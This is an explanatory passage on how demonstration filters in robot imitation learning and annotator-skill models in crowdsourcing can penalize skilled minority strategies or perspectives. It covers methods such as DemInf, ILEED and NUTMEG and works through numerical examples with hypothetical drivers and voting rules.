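In robot learning there is a second reason to want consistency, which has to do with the learner. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh set it out in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023), and Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, build on it. A cloned policy works if it keeps the robot in the kinds of situations that the demonstrator encountered. For a task with T steps, the argument uses this bound:

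mismatch in situations ≤ (1/T) × sum over steps t of (T − t) × mismatch in actions at step t

Early mismatches carry more weight because they affect everything that follows. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at step 1 has a weight of 99 and one at step 90 has a weight of 10. To keep the total small, the policy has to match the demonstrator's actions closely at every step, and Hejna and colleagues give three reasons why predictable actions make this easier:

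- A simple pattern of actions is easier to fit than a complicated one.
- Predictable demonstrators usually have one preferred action in a situation, so the learner has fewer alternatives to confuse or average.
- An unpredictable action may depend on something that the demonstrator could see and the robot's camera could not. The learner can't copy a response to information it doesn't have.

This argument explains why a learner would copy a predictable demonstrator more accurately. It holds even if the demonstrator's actions are bad, so it doesn't show that the demonstrator is skilled.

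Predictability alone would also reward a robot that did the same thing in every situation. Hejna and colleagues therefore score demonstrations by mutual information, the amount that knowing the situation reveals about the action:

mutual information = uncertainty about the action − uncertainty about the action once the situation is known

Suppose a corridor bends left half the time and right half the time. If a driver always turns with the bend, our uncertainty about the turn is one bit before we see the corridor and zero bits afterward, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A driver who turns at random gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one who always turns left gets 0 − 0 = 0. The two terms are much like those in CWS, with the first measuring discrimination and the second inconsistency. Mutual information also shares a weakness with CWS, since a driver who always turns into the wall gets 1 bit. Hejna and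 colleagues address this by assuming that every demonstration completes the task.

### Scoring demonstrations with DemInf

Their method, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information of the whole dataset. It works like this:

1. Neural networks compress every situation, and every short run of actions, into a short list of numbers, so that similar ones end up close together.
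2. For each moment in a demonstration, DemInf searches the dataset for the k moments that are most similar in both situation and action. The distance to the kth of them sets a radius.
3. It counts how many other moments have a situation within that radius (nₛ) and how many have an action within it (nₐ). The moment's score is −ψ(nₛ + 1) − ψ(nₐ + 1), plus a constant. The function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so larger counts mean a lower score.
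4. It averages the scores over each demonstration, and the user drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If other recordings show the same action in similar situations, the search finds its k matches within a small radius. If they show different actions, the radius has to grow to include more situations, which lowers the score.

The averaging in step 4 matters because hard moments can be unpredictable even when a good operator performs them. In the better demonstrations of Square, the nut-placing task, scores were high while the arm moved freely and lowest while it grasped the nut, because it is difficult to predict exactly when the gripper will close. A filter that dropped individual low-scoring moments would have removed the grasp. Pauses cause the opposite problem, because a robot standing still is perfectly predictable, so Hejna and colleagues advise removing them before using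 the method.

DemInf worked well on data of mixed quality. In a simulated task where an arm moves a can between bins, policies trained on the data it selected did over 10% better than policies trained on everything. On the Square task, it was the only filter tested that beat training on the full dataset. Tests on a real arm used demonstrations that were half expert and half deliberately flawed, with mistakes such as dropped objects and jerky movements. On a dish-rack task, DemInf separated the two halves as well as the human labels did. On a harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on the half DemInf selected was much better than training on a random half, but slightly worse than training on everything.

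These results support using DemInf to remove poor demonstrations. But the poor demonstrations on the real arm were deliberately poor, and none of these tests measured what happens to a good strategy that few people use.

### One person's consistency and the whole dataset's predictability

DemInf compares each recording with the entire dataset, without using the names of the people who made them. That makes it something other than a test of whether each person is consistent. If we do know the names, we can split the unpredictability of the pooled data exactly:

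pooled unpredictability = average unpredictability within each person + what a person's identity reveals about their action

The last term measures disagreement between people. If each of the ten drivers from the beginning always passes the obstacle on the same side, seven on the left and three on the right, then each driver is perfectly predictable and the first term is zero. The pooled data still have 0.88 bits of unpredictability, all from the last term. If the ten drivers instead choose a side at random on every run, going left 70% of the time, the pooled unpredictability is again 0.88 bits, but all of it comes from the first term. Without the drivers' names, the data from the two groups look identical. Dropping the three drivers who go right would make the first group's data perfectly predictable by removing disagreement, since no driver in that group was inconsistent.

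A score based on pooled predictability is therefore partly an agreement-based estimate under another name. It is not a simple headcount, however. The contribution of a single action to mutual information is

log₂(share of the action in this situation / share of the action in the whole dataset)

Suppose steering left and steering right each make up 10% of all the actions in the data. At the obstacle, going left contributes log₂(0.7/0.1) = 2.81 bits and going right contributes log₂(0.3/0.1) = 1.58 bits, so the minority gets the lower score. But if steering left makes up 7% of all actions and steering right only 3%, both contribute 3.32 bits. A minority strategy scores lower when its movements are common elsewhere in the data, but it can score as high as the majority strategy if they are rare elsewhere.

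Calculating consistency separately for each person would avoid the problem but leave less data for each estimate. Hejna and colleagues developed DemInf for datasets of 50 to 300 demonstrations, and a single operator in the Square dataset recorded 50.

In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024) studied which features of people's movements show the kind of consistency that helps a robot learn. In one study, 24 people taught a robot to press buttons, and in another, 30 people taught a different robot to pick up and place objects. More consistent demonstrations led to higher success rates in both, including in situations the demonstrations had not covered. However, no single measure may work everywhere. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) examined path length and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which earlier work had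 linked to consistency, and found that their relationship to quality varied across tasks and datasets.

Smoothness scores rate a recording by its own motion, without a reference demonstration, as in *Learning from the Best* (2026), so they don't depend on how many demonstrators used the same strategy. They can still penalize a strategy that needs more starts and stops, and they may miss the errors that matter most. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based only on actions missed structural errors, and that filtering demonstrations with them did not improve the trained policy.

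### What the filters do to less common strategies

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested DemInf on data with two good strategies. A robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin into place, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the robot couldn't see, and sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time.

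DemInf rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality because they were more varied, but it removed demonstrations from both groups fairly evenly. Sliding therefore remained the main strategy, and the trained robot kept using it. A filter that used the results of test runs favored pick-and-place, and its policies succeeded at least 84% of the time. In this case the less common strategy was better, but the score based on predictability did not reflect that.

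The bin experiment can't show whether the pick-and-place strategy scored low because it was rare or because it was varied, but another experiment in *CUPID* helps. A robot had to take a book off a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if it stood alone or vertically if another book lay on top. The dataset had 60 demonstrations of each strategy. DemInf still preferred the horizontal pull, which varied less, and filtering with DemInf barely improved the robot's performance. Rarity can't explain this preference because the two strategies were equally common, so DemInf seems to penalize variable movement whether or not it is in the minority. Isolating the effect of rarity would require two equally regular strategies in unequal numbers.

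The robot may not benefit even when a filter picks out the skilled operators. Of the filters Agia and colleagues compared on mixed-skill simulated tasks, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the best human quality ratings. But policies trained on data selected for its effect on performance did as well as or better than policies trained on DemInf's selection. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, which conflicts with the improvement Hejna and colleagues reported on the same task. The results may differ because Agia and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which can represent several different actions for one situation and so have less to gain from uniform data.

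*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the same gap. It compares several filters, though not DemInf, on the 300 Square demonstrations. Of the 75 shortest recordings, 60 came from the higher-skill operators and 3 from the lower-skill ones. A policy trained on only those 75 succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for 75 recordings picked at random and 79.7% for all 300. No filter did significantly better than the full dataset on any task, but the results are uncertain enough that useful gains remain possible.

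They also tried filters that favor variety over predictability by keeping the recordings that add the most variety. This should have helped if variety came mainly from good but unusual strategies. On Square, one such filter kept 51 recordings from lower-skill operators and only 2 from higher-skill ones, and the success rate fell to 41.7%. Differences in skill may not explain the whole drop, since two other variety filters kept the same mix of operators as each other but reached 47.0% and 58.0%. Still, the selection fits the Anna Karenina principle, since much of the unusual behavior in a mixed dataset is bad. Favoring rare behavior is therefore not a way to protect a good minority strategy.

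## Why disagreement can be a second right answer

Another way to protect a good minority strategy is to stop assuming that a task has only one right answer. Researchers who work with human labels for text and images have developed this idea extensively, under the name perspectivism. They argue that some disagreement is information, and that merging everyone's labels into one discards it.

The argument depends on the distinction between systematic and random disagreement, which Xu and Jurgens use to organize their survey. If someone departs from the majority in a consistent pattern, a model can learn the pattern and predict that person's next label, but it can't learn anything useful from an accidental click. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The community members probably understood the language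 better, but an agreement-based estimate would give higher skill scores to whichever group was larger.

### Schools of thought

In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) tried to score workers without assuming a single right answer. They gave 402 online workers nine tasks. In three, workers picked out the pictures that contained sky, a building or a computer; in four, they counted objects; and in two, they chose the six most beautiful of twelve pictures. Workers split into groups even on the simplest tasks. For example, many decided that the view of outer space from the Moon did not count as sky.

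The method compares every pair of workers on a task and turns the distance between their answers into a probability that they belong to the same school of thought. Adding up these probabilities gives each worker an expected group size. The method then looks for the numbers that best fit

group size ≈ worker reliability × task clarity

Clarity ranged from 69.4 for counting five people to 10.2 for counting apples half hidden in a tree. A worker with a reliability of 5 should therefore be in a group of about 347 people on the first task and about 51 on the second. Being in a small group does little to lower a worker's skill estimate when everyone else's group is small too, as on the beauty tasks.

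But the remedy only partly solves the problem. Suppose 300 workers belong to one school on every task, 100 belong to another, and one worker gives answers that match nobody else's. If the groups are perfectly clear-cut, their reliabilities are in the ratio 300 to 100 to 1. The method separates the smaller school from the worker with scattered answers, which is an improvement. But it still rates members of the smaller school as one third as reliable as members of the larger one, only because their group is smaller. Tian and Zhu defend the assumption, writing that "it is not restrictive to trust the behavior of the majority of workers."

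For example, the picture in one of their counting tasks contained 65 drawings of human-like figures. Some workers answered zero, presumably because they did not count drawings as people.

| Picture | True count | Average of all workers | Ten workers rated most reliable by group size | Ten workers who answered zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like drawings | 65 | 53.7 | 65 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
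| Animals | 8 | 9.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Apples | 27 | 22.9 | 26 | 24.05 |

The last column comes from an older method that Tian and Zhu ran for comparison. From some starting points, it happened to give high ratings to ten of the workers who answered zero. On average, these ten counted the people and the animals correctly and came closer on the apples than the average worker. They could clearly count, so their zeros do not look careless. Tian and Zhu's method still always rates the workers who answered 65 above those who answered zero, because more workers answered 65.

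### One true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, remove the comparison between groups altogether. Their model extends MACE, a 2013 model that infers one true label per item and how often each annotator labels carelessly. NUTMEG assumes that labels come about like this:

1. Every item has a separate true label for each subpopulation of annotators, such as each age group. Two subpopulations may have the same true label or different ones.
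2. Every annotator has a competence θ, the probability that they label an item with care.
3. An annotator who takes care gives the true label of their own subpopulation.
4. An annotator who doesn't take care picks a label according to personal habit, without regard to the item. This label can be right by chance.

The probability that an annotator gives label a is then

θ × (1 if a is their group's true label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × (how often they pick a when careless)

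This is ILEED's formula with the group's true label in place of the shared policy. As in the Dawid–Skene loop, the software infers the true labels and the competences together.

Suppose, for example, that everyone has a θ of 0.8 and flips a coin when careless, so that each person gives their group's true label 90% of the time. Four members of the larger group label a comment "polite," and one member of the smaller group labels it "rude." If there is one true label for everybody, the comment is almost certainly polite, and the chance that the fifth annotator was careless is over 99%. If each group has its own true label, that chance is 20%, the same as before anyone saw the label. When a second member of the smaller group labels the comment, the chance that the first was careless drops to 12% if the second also answers "rude" and rises to 56% if the second answers "polite."

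So NUTMEG still produces an agreement-based estimate of skill, but it compares people only with members of their own group.

Ivey and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they could set the true answers. They created 150 annotators, put 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and gave each annotator a rate of careless labeling. They also created 500 items with two possible labels. The two groups had opposite true labels on some share of the items, which the researchers varied from none to all. Each item received five labels from randomly chosen annotators.

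As the share of divisive items rose, MACE, Dawid and Skene's model and three other single-truth methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels but stayed accurate for the majority. This is largely to be expected, because when there are only two labels, a method that always recovers the majority's label is wrong about the minority on every divisive item. If 30% of items are divisive, it can recover the minority's label on only 70% of items. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups, though it was less accurate for the minority.

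NUTMEG also gave better skill estimates, with an average correlation between estimated and true competence of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE's correlations did not differ significantly between minority and majority members. But correlation can't show whether a method marks down a whole group, because subtracting the same amount from every minority member's score would leave that group's correlation unchanged. Ivey and colleagues warn that traditional models can make high-quality annotators look like low-quality ones.

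### What separate labels cost

NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input and enough data from every group. If each item gets five labels from randomly chosen annotators and 20% of annotators are in the minority, about a third of the items have no minority label. NUTMEG can fill such a gap by averaging the minority's labels on other items that the majority labeled the same way.

Ivey and colleagues also varied the size of the minority, with 20% of items divisive and 10% of labels careless. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's true labels when it made up 30% of the annotators, but matching that accuracy for a 10% minority would have taken more than fifteen. A method that gave the minority the majority's correct labels would score 80%. NUTMEG may therefore not help the smallest groups much unless researchers recruit more of their members.

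The groups also have to match the ways annotators disagree. Using real ratings, Ivey and colleagues divided people by gender, age, race or education and trained language models on the resulting labels. These models predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority or MACE labels did, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. When the researchers read the offensiveness data, they found that some annotators objected to vulgar words in an encouraging message, while others excused unkind statements they may have read as sarcastic. People of the same age or gender can easily differ in these judgments. Xu and Jurgens report similarly mixed findings across the field and caution against assuming that an individual shares the typical view of their demographic group.

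NUTMEG assumes that every careful member of a group gives the same label. If careful members differ, it scores the dissenters as careless, so the original problem returns within the group.

### Finding groups from the labels

Grouping annotators by how they label would avoid the need for demographic information. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of annotators agreed and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into three or five groups. They then trained a model for each group and combined the models' predictions by vote. The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, labeled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech, but the researchers clustered annotators in only 15. In each of the other 25, the same few people had labeled every item, and the researchers treated each person as a group.

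The study uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every label equal weight, however rare. Training one model per cluster gave an average score of 61.4 over the 15 datasets, compared with 52.7 for a model trained on majority labels and about 52 for one model per annotator.

Some of that gain is unrelated to perspectives, because the majority-label model apparently learned nothing on three of the datasets. It scored 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4 on them, almost exactly what a model would score by giving every text the most common label. Without those three datasets, the advantage of clustering shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.3.

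The test also counted majority labels as the correct answers, so it shows that clusters can help predict the majority's view, but not that they preserve other views. The number of clusters also doesn't show how many perspectives there were, because Belay and colleagues set it in advance. They based it mainly on how many labels each item had and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties. An algorithm set to produce three clusters will do so however many perspectives there are, and it will assign careless annotators to those clusters too.

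### Skilled annotators who disagree

Researchers have better evidence that disagreement can be more than noise when they have separately checked how carefully people worked. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of them.

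The researchers had hidden 450 clear cases among the comments. All nine annotators got at least 95% of these right. When the same comment came up again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. Yet they differed widely in how often they answered "sexist," from 33.2% to 55.3% of the time among the Moroccan annotators.

A model with one true label per comment would have to count much of that gap as errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga think the gap may reflect different thresholds for what counts as sexist. The checks support this explanation, since these annotators were both accurate and consistent, but the support is limited because clear cases do not test the boundary, where the annotators disagreed.

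Majority labels also made different models look alike. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 79.9 on macro-F1 over the three dialects, and a smaller Arabic model trained on the data scored 77.1. But GPT-5.6 Terra labeled too many comments sexist, while the smaller model more often missed comments that all three annotators considered sexist. Of 89 false alarms that GPT-5.6 Terra raised and the smaller models did not, 35 were on religious advice about women's dress or behavior, and all three annotators had labeled 23 of those "not sexist." GPT-5.6 Terra also agreed with two of the Moroccan annotators on 83% to 85% of test comments but with the one who used the word "sexist" most strictly on only 73%, so grading annotators by their agreement with the model would have given that person the lowest score.

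The smaller models and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that had split the annotators, compared with 9% to 23% of the comments that had not. Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained models on the share of people who had answered "sexist," but this did not solve the problem. The predictions mostly moved closer to the annotators on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones. None of the models reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about.

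### Separate strategies in imitation learning

Demonstrators can disagree as much as annotators, even when they are all skilled. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which airline pilots flew a set flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single flight and ignore the rest.

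Chen and colleagues wanted to use all the data. Their method, MSRD, learns a reward function for each strategy and splits it into two parts:

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × extra reward for strategy i

The number αᵢ sets how much the strategy matters relative to the task. In tennis, all players share the task of winning the point, but one player's strategy may be to rush the net and another's to stay back. During training, a penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, so anything the strategies have in common tends to end up in the task reward.

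The researchers tested MSRD on a simulated cart that had to keep a pendulum upright. They trained programs to do this in 20 styles, some leaning the pendulum slightly to the left and others to the right. The task reward MSRD learned had a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward. A standard method that learned one reward from all the demonstrations reached 0.51, because it treated some demonstrators' habits as part of the goal. The gap was smaller for a simulated one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, where MSRD reached 0.943 and the standard method 0.89. In another test, ten students guided a robot arm through three kinds of table tennis stroke. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls fed to it.

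For the drivers at the obstacle, MSRD could learn that everyone wants to get past safely and that some also prefer the right side. But it needs a label for the strategy in each demonstration. It also assumes that every demonstrator is close to optimal, so it neither needs nor includes a skill estimate.

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) describes FLAIR, a later method that works without labels. FLAIR takes demonstrations one at a time and tries to reproduce each by blending the strategies it already has. If the best blend is not close enough, FLAIR trains a new strategy on that demonstration alone, and keeps the new strategy only if it fits better than the blend. In one simulated experiment, 100 demonstrations produced about eleven strategies.

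If the first driver passes on the left, FLAIR starts with a left-hand strategy. When the first driver passes on the right, no blend of existing strategies will work, so FLAIR adds another, whether three drivers go right or only one. This removes the bias toward large groups that Tian and Zhu's method retains, but it also removes the protection that group size gave against bad demonstrations. FLAIR decides whether to add a strategy based on how well it matches the demonstration, and doesn't check whether the demonstration was any good. If a driver hits the obstacle in a new way, FLAIR could add that as a third strategy. The published simulations could not reveal this weakness, because their demonstrations came from programs that were rewarded both for doing the task and for being different.

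Methods that do estimate skill often assume a single target. Pan and colleagues (2026) model every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two patterns of behavior, one optimal and one suboptimal, in proportions set by the demonstrator's expertise. This model can represent both drivers who go left and drivers who go right, but only by treating one of the two choices as suboptimal.

### When errors become perspectives

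Critics can reply that this flexibility goes too far, because with enough groups any error can pass as a perspective. NUTMEG shows the problem most clearly if every annotator gets their own group. Each person then has their own true label for every item, so nobody else's answer can count against it. If careless people flip a coin between two labels, all values of θ fit the data equally well. Everyone is then like the lone annotator who answered "rude," whose chance of having been careless stayed at 20%. The model no longer discounts the minority unfairly, but it also can't detect carelessness.

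In *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built a model in which a worker's preferences determine which answer they see as correct, and the question's difficulty determines how likely they are to give that answer. They ran into the problem that either factor could explain all the disagreement by itself. People might answer differently because they saw different answers as correct, or because the question was hard and many got it wrong. Jin and colleagues also criticize Tian and Zhu for not separating these two causes.

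To solve this, they allowed only a few types of preference and chose the number by how well the model predicted unseen answers. One type worked best on four factual tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and two worked best on more subjective ones. On five subjective datasets, the resulting model matched the official answers more often than the best rival, by 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

However, Jin and colleagues still had to choose between the groups to give one answer per question, and they chose the largest. They mention that trusting the group with the highest average expertise instead might uncover a minority of experts. They preferred the largest group because most of their tasks were simple and the official answers were likely to be mainstream opinions.

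The results for NUTMEG also give some support to the critics' worry. When real disagreement between the simulated groups was very rare, NUTMEG overestimated it, and more careless labeling made the overestimate worse. NUTMEG was evidently counting some careless labels as real disagreement. MSRD has a similar ambiguity. It represents a person's style as a personal addition to the task reward, and its inventors suggest that a similar addition might also describe how someone falls short.

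Limiting the number of groups prevents random slips from being treated as a perspective, because slips do not form a pattern that helps predict new answers. But it does not exclude shared mistakes. If thirty workers misunderstand the instructions in the same way, their next answers are as predictable as those of thirty workers with an unusual but defensible view, so a clustering method would find a group in both cases.

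## When a skill estimate works as a majority vote

Most methods that estimate skill learn one policy from everyone and score each person against it, without allowing for schools of thought or separate strategies. The published formulas can be solved exactly for the ten drivers at the obstacle, which shows how such a method affects the three who pass on the right. The driver calculations below are original and apply those formulas to cases the papers do not cover.

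### The ten drivers' scores

Suppose each driver keeps to their usual side on 95% of runs, so the seven go left 95% of the time and the three go left 5% of the time. A cloned policy copies the overall rate:

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68% left

In ILEED's model, a driver follows the policy a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise chooses between the two actions with equal probability. If the policy goes left more than half the time, a driver with ρ = 1 goes left at the same rate as the policy, a driver with ρ = 0 goes left half the time, and other values of ρ give rates in between. No value of ρ gives a rate of 5%, so the closest match for the three drivers who go left that often is ρ = 0.

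ILEED searches for the fit that makes the recordings most probable. This is the same as minimizing the loss, which is the average of −ln(the probability the fit gives to what the driver did).

| Fit | Predicted for the seven | Predicted for the three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, everyone counts equally | 68% left | 68% left | 0.63 |
| ILEED, policy follows the seven | 95% left | 50% left | 0.35 |
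| ILEED, policy follows the three | 50% left | 5% left | 0.54 |

ILEED's loss is lowest when the policy follows the seven. The policy then goes left at least 95% of the time, and the three get the same score as people who flip a coin. That score is wrong, because a coin-flipper has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of going right 19 or more times in 20 runs. The three are exactly as predictable as the seven, but ILEED cannot represent someone who reliably does the opposite of the policy.

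### ILEED as a weighted vote

With two actions, ILEED's best fit is exactly the outcome of a vote. Each driver votes for the side they use more often. If p is the share of their runs on that side, their vote has

weight = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This weight is the number of bits by which the driver is more predictable than a coin flip. A driver who always keeps to the same side has a weight of 1, one who does so 95% of the time has 0.71, one who does so 75% of the time has 0.19, and one who chooses at random has 0. The side with the larger total weight becomes the policy, and everyone on the other side gets ρ = 0. In the example, the seven drivers have a total weight of 5.0 and the three have 2.1.

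In the gridworld tests by Beliaev and colleagues, one competent demonstrator could prevail over nine nearly random ones because those nine had almost no weight in the vote.

ILEED therefore favors the largest coherent group, which may not be the largest group. Suppose the three drivers go right every time, while the seven go left on only 75% of their runs. Most drivers still prefer the left, and 52.5% of the recordings go left. But the seven now have a total of 1.3 votes and the three have 3, so the policy goes right and the seven get scores of zero. For the policy to go left, the seven would have to go left on at least 87% of their runs.

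The amount of data matters too, because each driver's weight is multiplied by their number of recordings. If everyone keeps to their side 95% of the time but each of the three makes three times as many runs as each of the seven, the three supply 9 of every 16 recordings and the seven get scores of zero.

Giving consistent people more weight makes sense if inconsistency comes from carelessness, but careless people can also be consistent. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a paper on filtering out spammers (people who label without trying), notes that definitions differ on whether spammers are too random or too fixed. It also cites work showing that honest annotators can behave like spammers. ILEED discounts only random spammers, so someone who holds down the same key on every run still gets a full vote.

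### How an unused action can change the result

Most tasks offer more than two actions. Let there be K of them, and suppose a share s of people always take one action while everyone else always takes another. Nobody wavers. ILEED then has two candidate fits:

- It can keep both strategies. The policy takes the minority's action with probability s and the majority's with probability 1 − s, and everyone gets ρ = 1. The cost is H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).
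- It can erase the minority. The policy always takes the majority's action, so the majority costs nothing. The minority get ρ = 0, which gives each of the K actions a probability of 1/K. The cost is s ln K.

Any compromise between the two costs more than the better of them. ILEED therefore erases the minority when

s ln K < H(s)

| Number of actions (K) | ILEED erases minorities smaller than |
|---|---|
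| 2 to 4 | 50% (every minority) |
| 5 | 42% |
| 7 | 32% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 100 | 2.7% |

With a minority of 30%, the result changes between seven and eight actions. If the robot has seven controls and the drivers have recorded 1,000 decisions, erasing the three minority drivers makes those recordings more than 500 billion times as probable as keeping the three does. If an engineer then adds an eighth control, a horn that nobody ever uses, keeping the three makes the same recordings about 430,000 times as probable as erasing them does.

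The horn changes the result, though it is not evidence of which side is better, because someone picking controls at random would sometimes press it. That makes random driving a worse explanation for the three. Collecting more data would not help, since it would multiply the difference in score without changing its sign.

Even when two groups are equal, ILEED can treat one as unskilled if there are few actions. Beliaev and colleagues illustrate ILEED with a small invented task that has three actions and two demonstrators. In one situation, two of the actions are equally good, both demonstrators use each of them half the time, and ILEED correctly learns to use both. Suppose instead that one demonstrator always took the first good action and the other always took the second. For that situation alone, the loss would be 0.69 if ILEED learned from both demonstrators and 0.55 if it treated one as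 unskilled. ILEED would therefore dismiss one of two equally good demonstrators, and nothing in the data would determine which.

The starting guess can affect whether ILEED keeps the minority strategy. With seven actions and a 30% minority, the fit that keeps both strategies and the fit that leaves out the minority strategy are both stable, meaning that small adjustments lead back to them. ILEED may therefore settle on the one that keeps both, even though it fits the data less well. But in the gridworld tests, Beliaev and colleagues ran the method from 20 starting points and kept the run with the best fit, which makes ILEED more likely to leave out the minority strategy. They used no restarts in the robot-arm test.

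### What changes in a longer task

These thresholds assume a single situation, equal amounts of data from everyone, and a policy that can represent any probabilities. Real tasks have many situations, and demonstrators who disagree in one may act alike in all the others.

That can protect a minority if each person has a single overall score. Suppose there are two actions, everyone is consistent, and a fraction f of decisions take place at an obstacle. Everywhere else, all ten drivers do the same thing, so giving the three a score of zero would worsen the predictions of what they do there. The loss from keeping both strategies is f × H(s), and the loss from giving the minority a score of zero is s × H(f), as long as f is no more than half. The right-hand route is kept when f is smaller than s, which for the three drivers means that obstacles must account for less than 30% of decisions.

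ILEED can also let scores vary with the situation, which removes this protection. The three can then score low at obstacles and high everywhere else, so they lose influence only where they disagree with the majority.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a low score widens the policy's bell curves without moving their centers, which can protect the minority in another way. Suppose the seven majority drivers steer about 30 degrees left and the three minority drivers about 30 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A policy with two peaks fits both groups, and its average loss is 0.61 higher than that of a policy given each driver's group in advance. A policy with one peak on the left can fit the three only with an extremely wide curve, which raises the loss by 0.3 × ln 30, or 1.02, so keeping both peaks gives a lower loss.

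But this depends on how precisely people steer. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the penalty for the wide curve is only 0.54, and the single peak fits better. With a minority of 30%, two peaks fit better only if the two strategies are at least about 7.6 standard deviations apart.

Some policies can have only one peak. With such a policy, cloning steers 12 degrees left, as in the first section, while ILEED would put the peak almost exactly at 30 degrees left and get past the obstacle. Discarding the minority is useful here because the policy cannot represent both routes, even though the three in the minority did nothing wrong.

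### Distances between people

Methods that compare people directly, without learning a policy, also penalize a minority. To measure the penalty, we can place the two targets on a number line, with 70% of people aiming at +1 and 30% at −1. Everyone's attempts scatter around their own target with a variance of 0.2, so everyone is equally precise.

The distance theorem of Meir and colleagues requires a true answer, so take the midpoint, 0. Everyone then has an error of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the average error is also 1.2. A person's bias is +1 or −1, and the average bias is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The expected distances from other people are

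majority member: 1.2 + 1.2 − 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 1.6

minority member: 1.2 + 1.2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.2

The two distances are the same whether the truth is +1 or −1, because the distance between two people does not depend on the truth. A majority member would need a variance of 1.8, nine times everyone else's, to score as badly as a precise minority member.

Half the average distance between people is 1.04 here, and subtracting it gives estimated errors of 0.56 for the majority and 2.16 for the minority. For numerical answers, Meir and colleagues recommend weighting each person by one divided by their estimated error, so a majority member counts 3.9 times as much as a minority member. This weighting raises the average answer from 0.4 to 0.8.

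This is a big improvement if everyone shares a target at +1, but if there are two targets, the weighting has moved the answer toward the larger group. Meir and colleagues also prove that, for numerical answers, their basic method gives the same weights as scoring each person by their distance from the plain average, so it is a consensus method even though it only compares pairs of people.

### Erased votes and reversed votes

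A score of zero removes the three drivers' influence. The log-odds weights from the first section can do something worse. If the inferred answer is "left", a driver who goes right 95% of the time agrees with it only 5% of the time and gets a weight of

ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

Each vote this driver casts for the right now counts as 2.94 votes for the left. If the seven each have a weight of 2.94 and vote left, they contribute 20.6 to the left's total. When the three competent people vote right, they raise that total to 29.4, which increases the system's confidence in the left.

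Reversing someone's votes makes sense if everyone is trying to give the same correct answer. Someone who has mixed up the "yes" and "no" buttons is wrong 95% of the time, and flipping their answers recovers good information. ILEED would discard those answers, because ρ never goes below zero and so it cannot reverse votes. It therefore uses less of the available information than methods that can, but it also does less harm to people who disagree with the majority.

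More options make reversal less likely. With K options and mistakes spread evenly, Meir and colleagues multiply the odds by K − 1, so the weight becomes negative only when agreement falls below 1/K. Someone who agrees 5% of the time gets a weight of −1.15 with seven options, zero with twenty, and +1.65 with a hundred. As with ILEED, adding options that nobody chooses can change someone's influence.

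### Estimating an answer or counting votes

One calculation can both remove noise and settle a disagreement, and voting theorists have long studied this double role. Conitzer and Sandholm contrast the view that votes are noisy signals of a correct outcome with the view that people simply have different preferences and vote to find a compromise.

They then looked for noise models that would make familiar voting rules the best way to estimate a correct outcome. For a simple count between two options, it is enough to assume that each voter is twice as likely to pick the better option as the worse one. Seven votes for the left option and three for the right are then 2⁷/2³ = 16 times as probable if the left is better than if the right is. If both options were equally likely to be better beforehand, the left is better with 94% probability. Someone who only counts the votes also picks the left,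 but learns nothing about which option is better.

Logarithms turn estimation from independent votes into counting. The votes' probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of that product is a sum, so each vote adds points to each possible outcome. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, proves that a rule can be read as an estimate of this kind exactly when it works by adding up points. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) states that a rule maximizes voters' total utility, under some definition of utility, if and only if it is the best estimate under some noise model.

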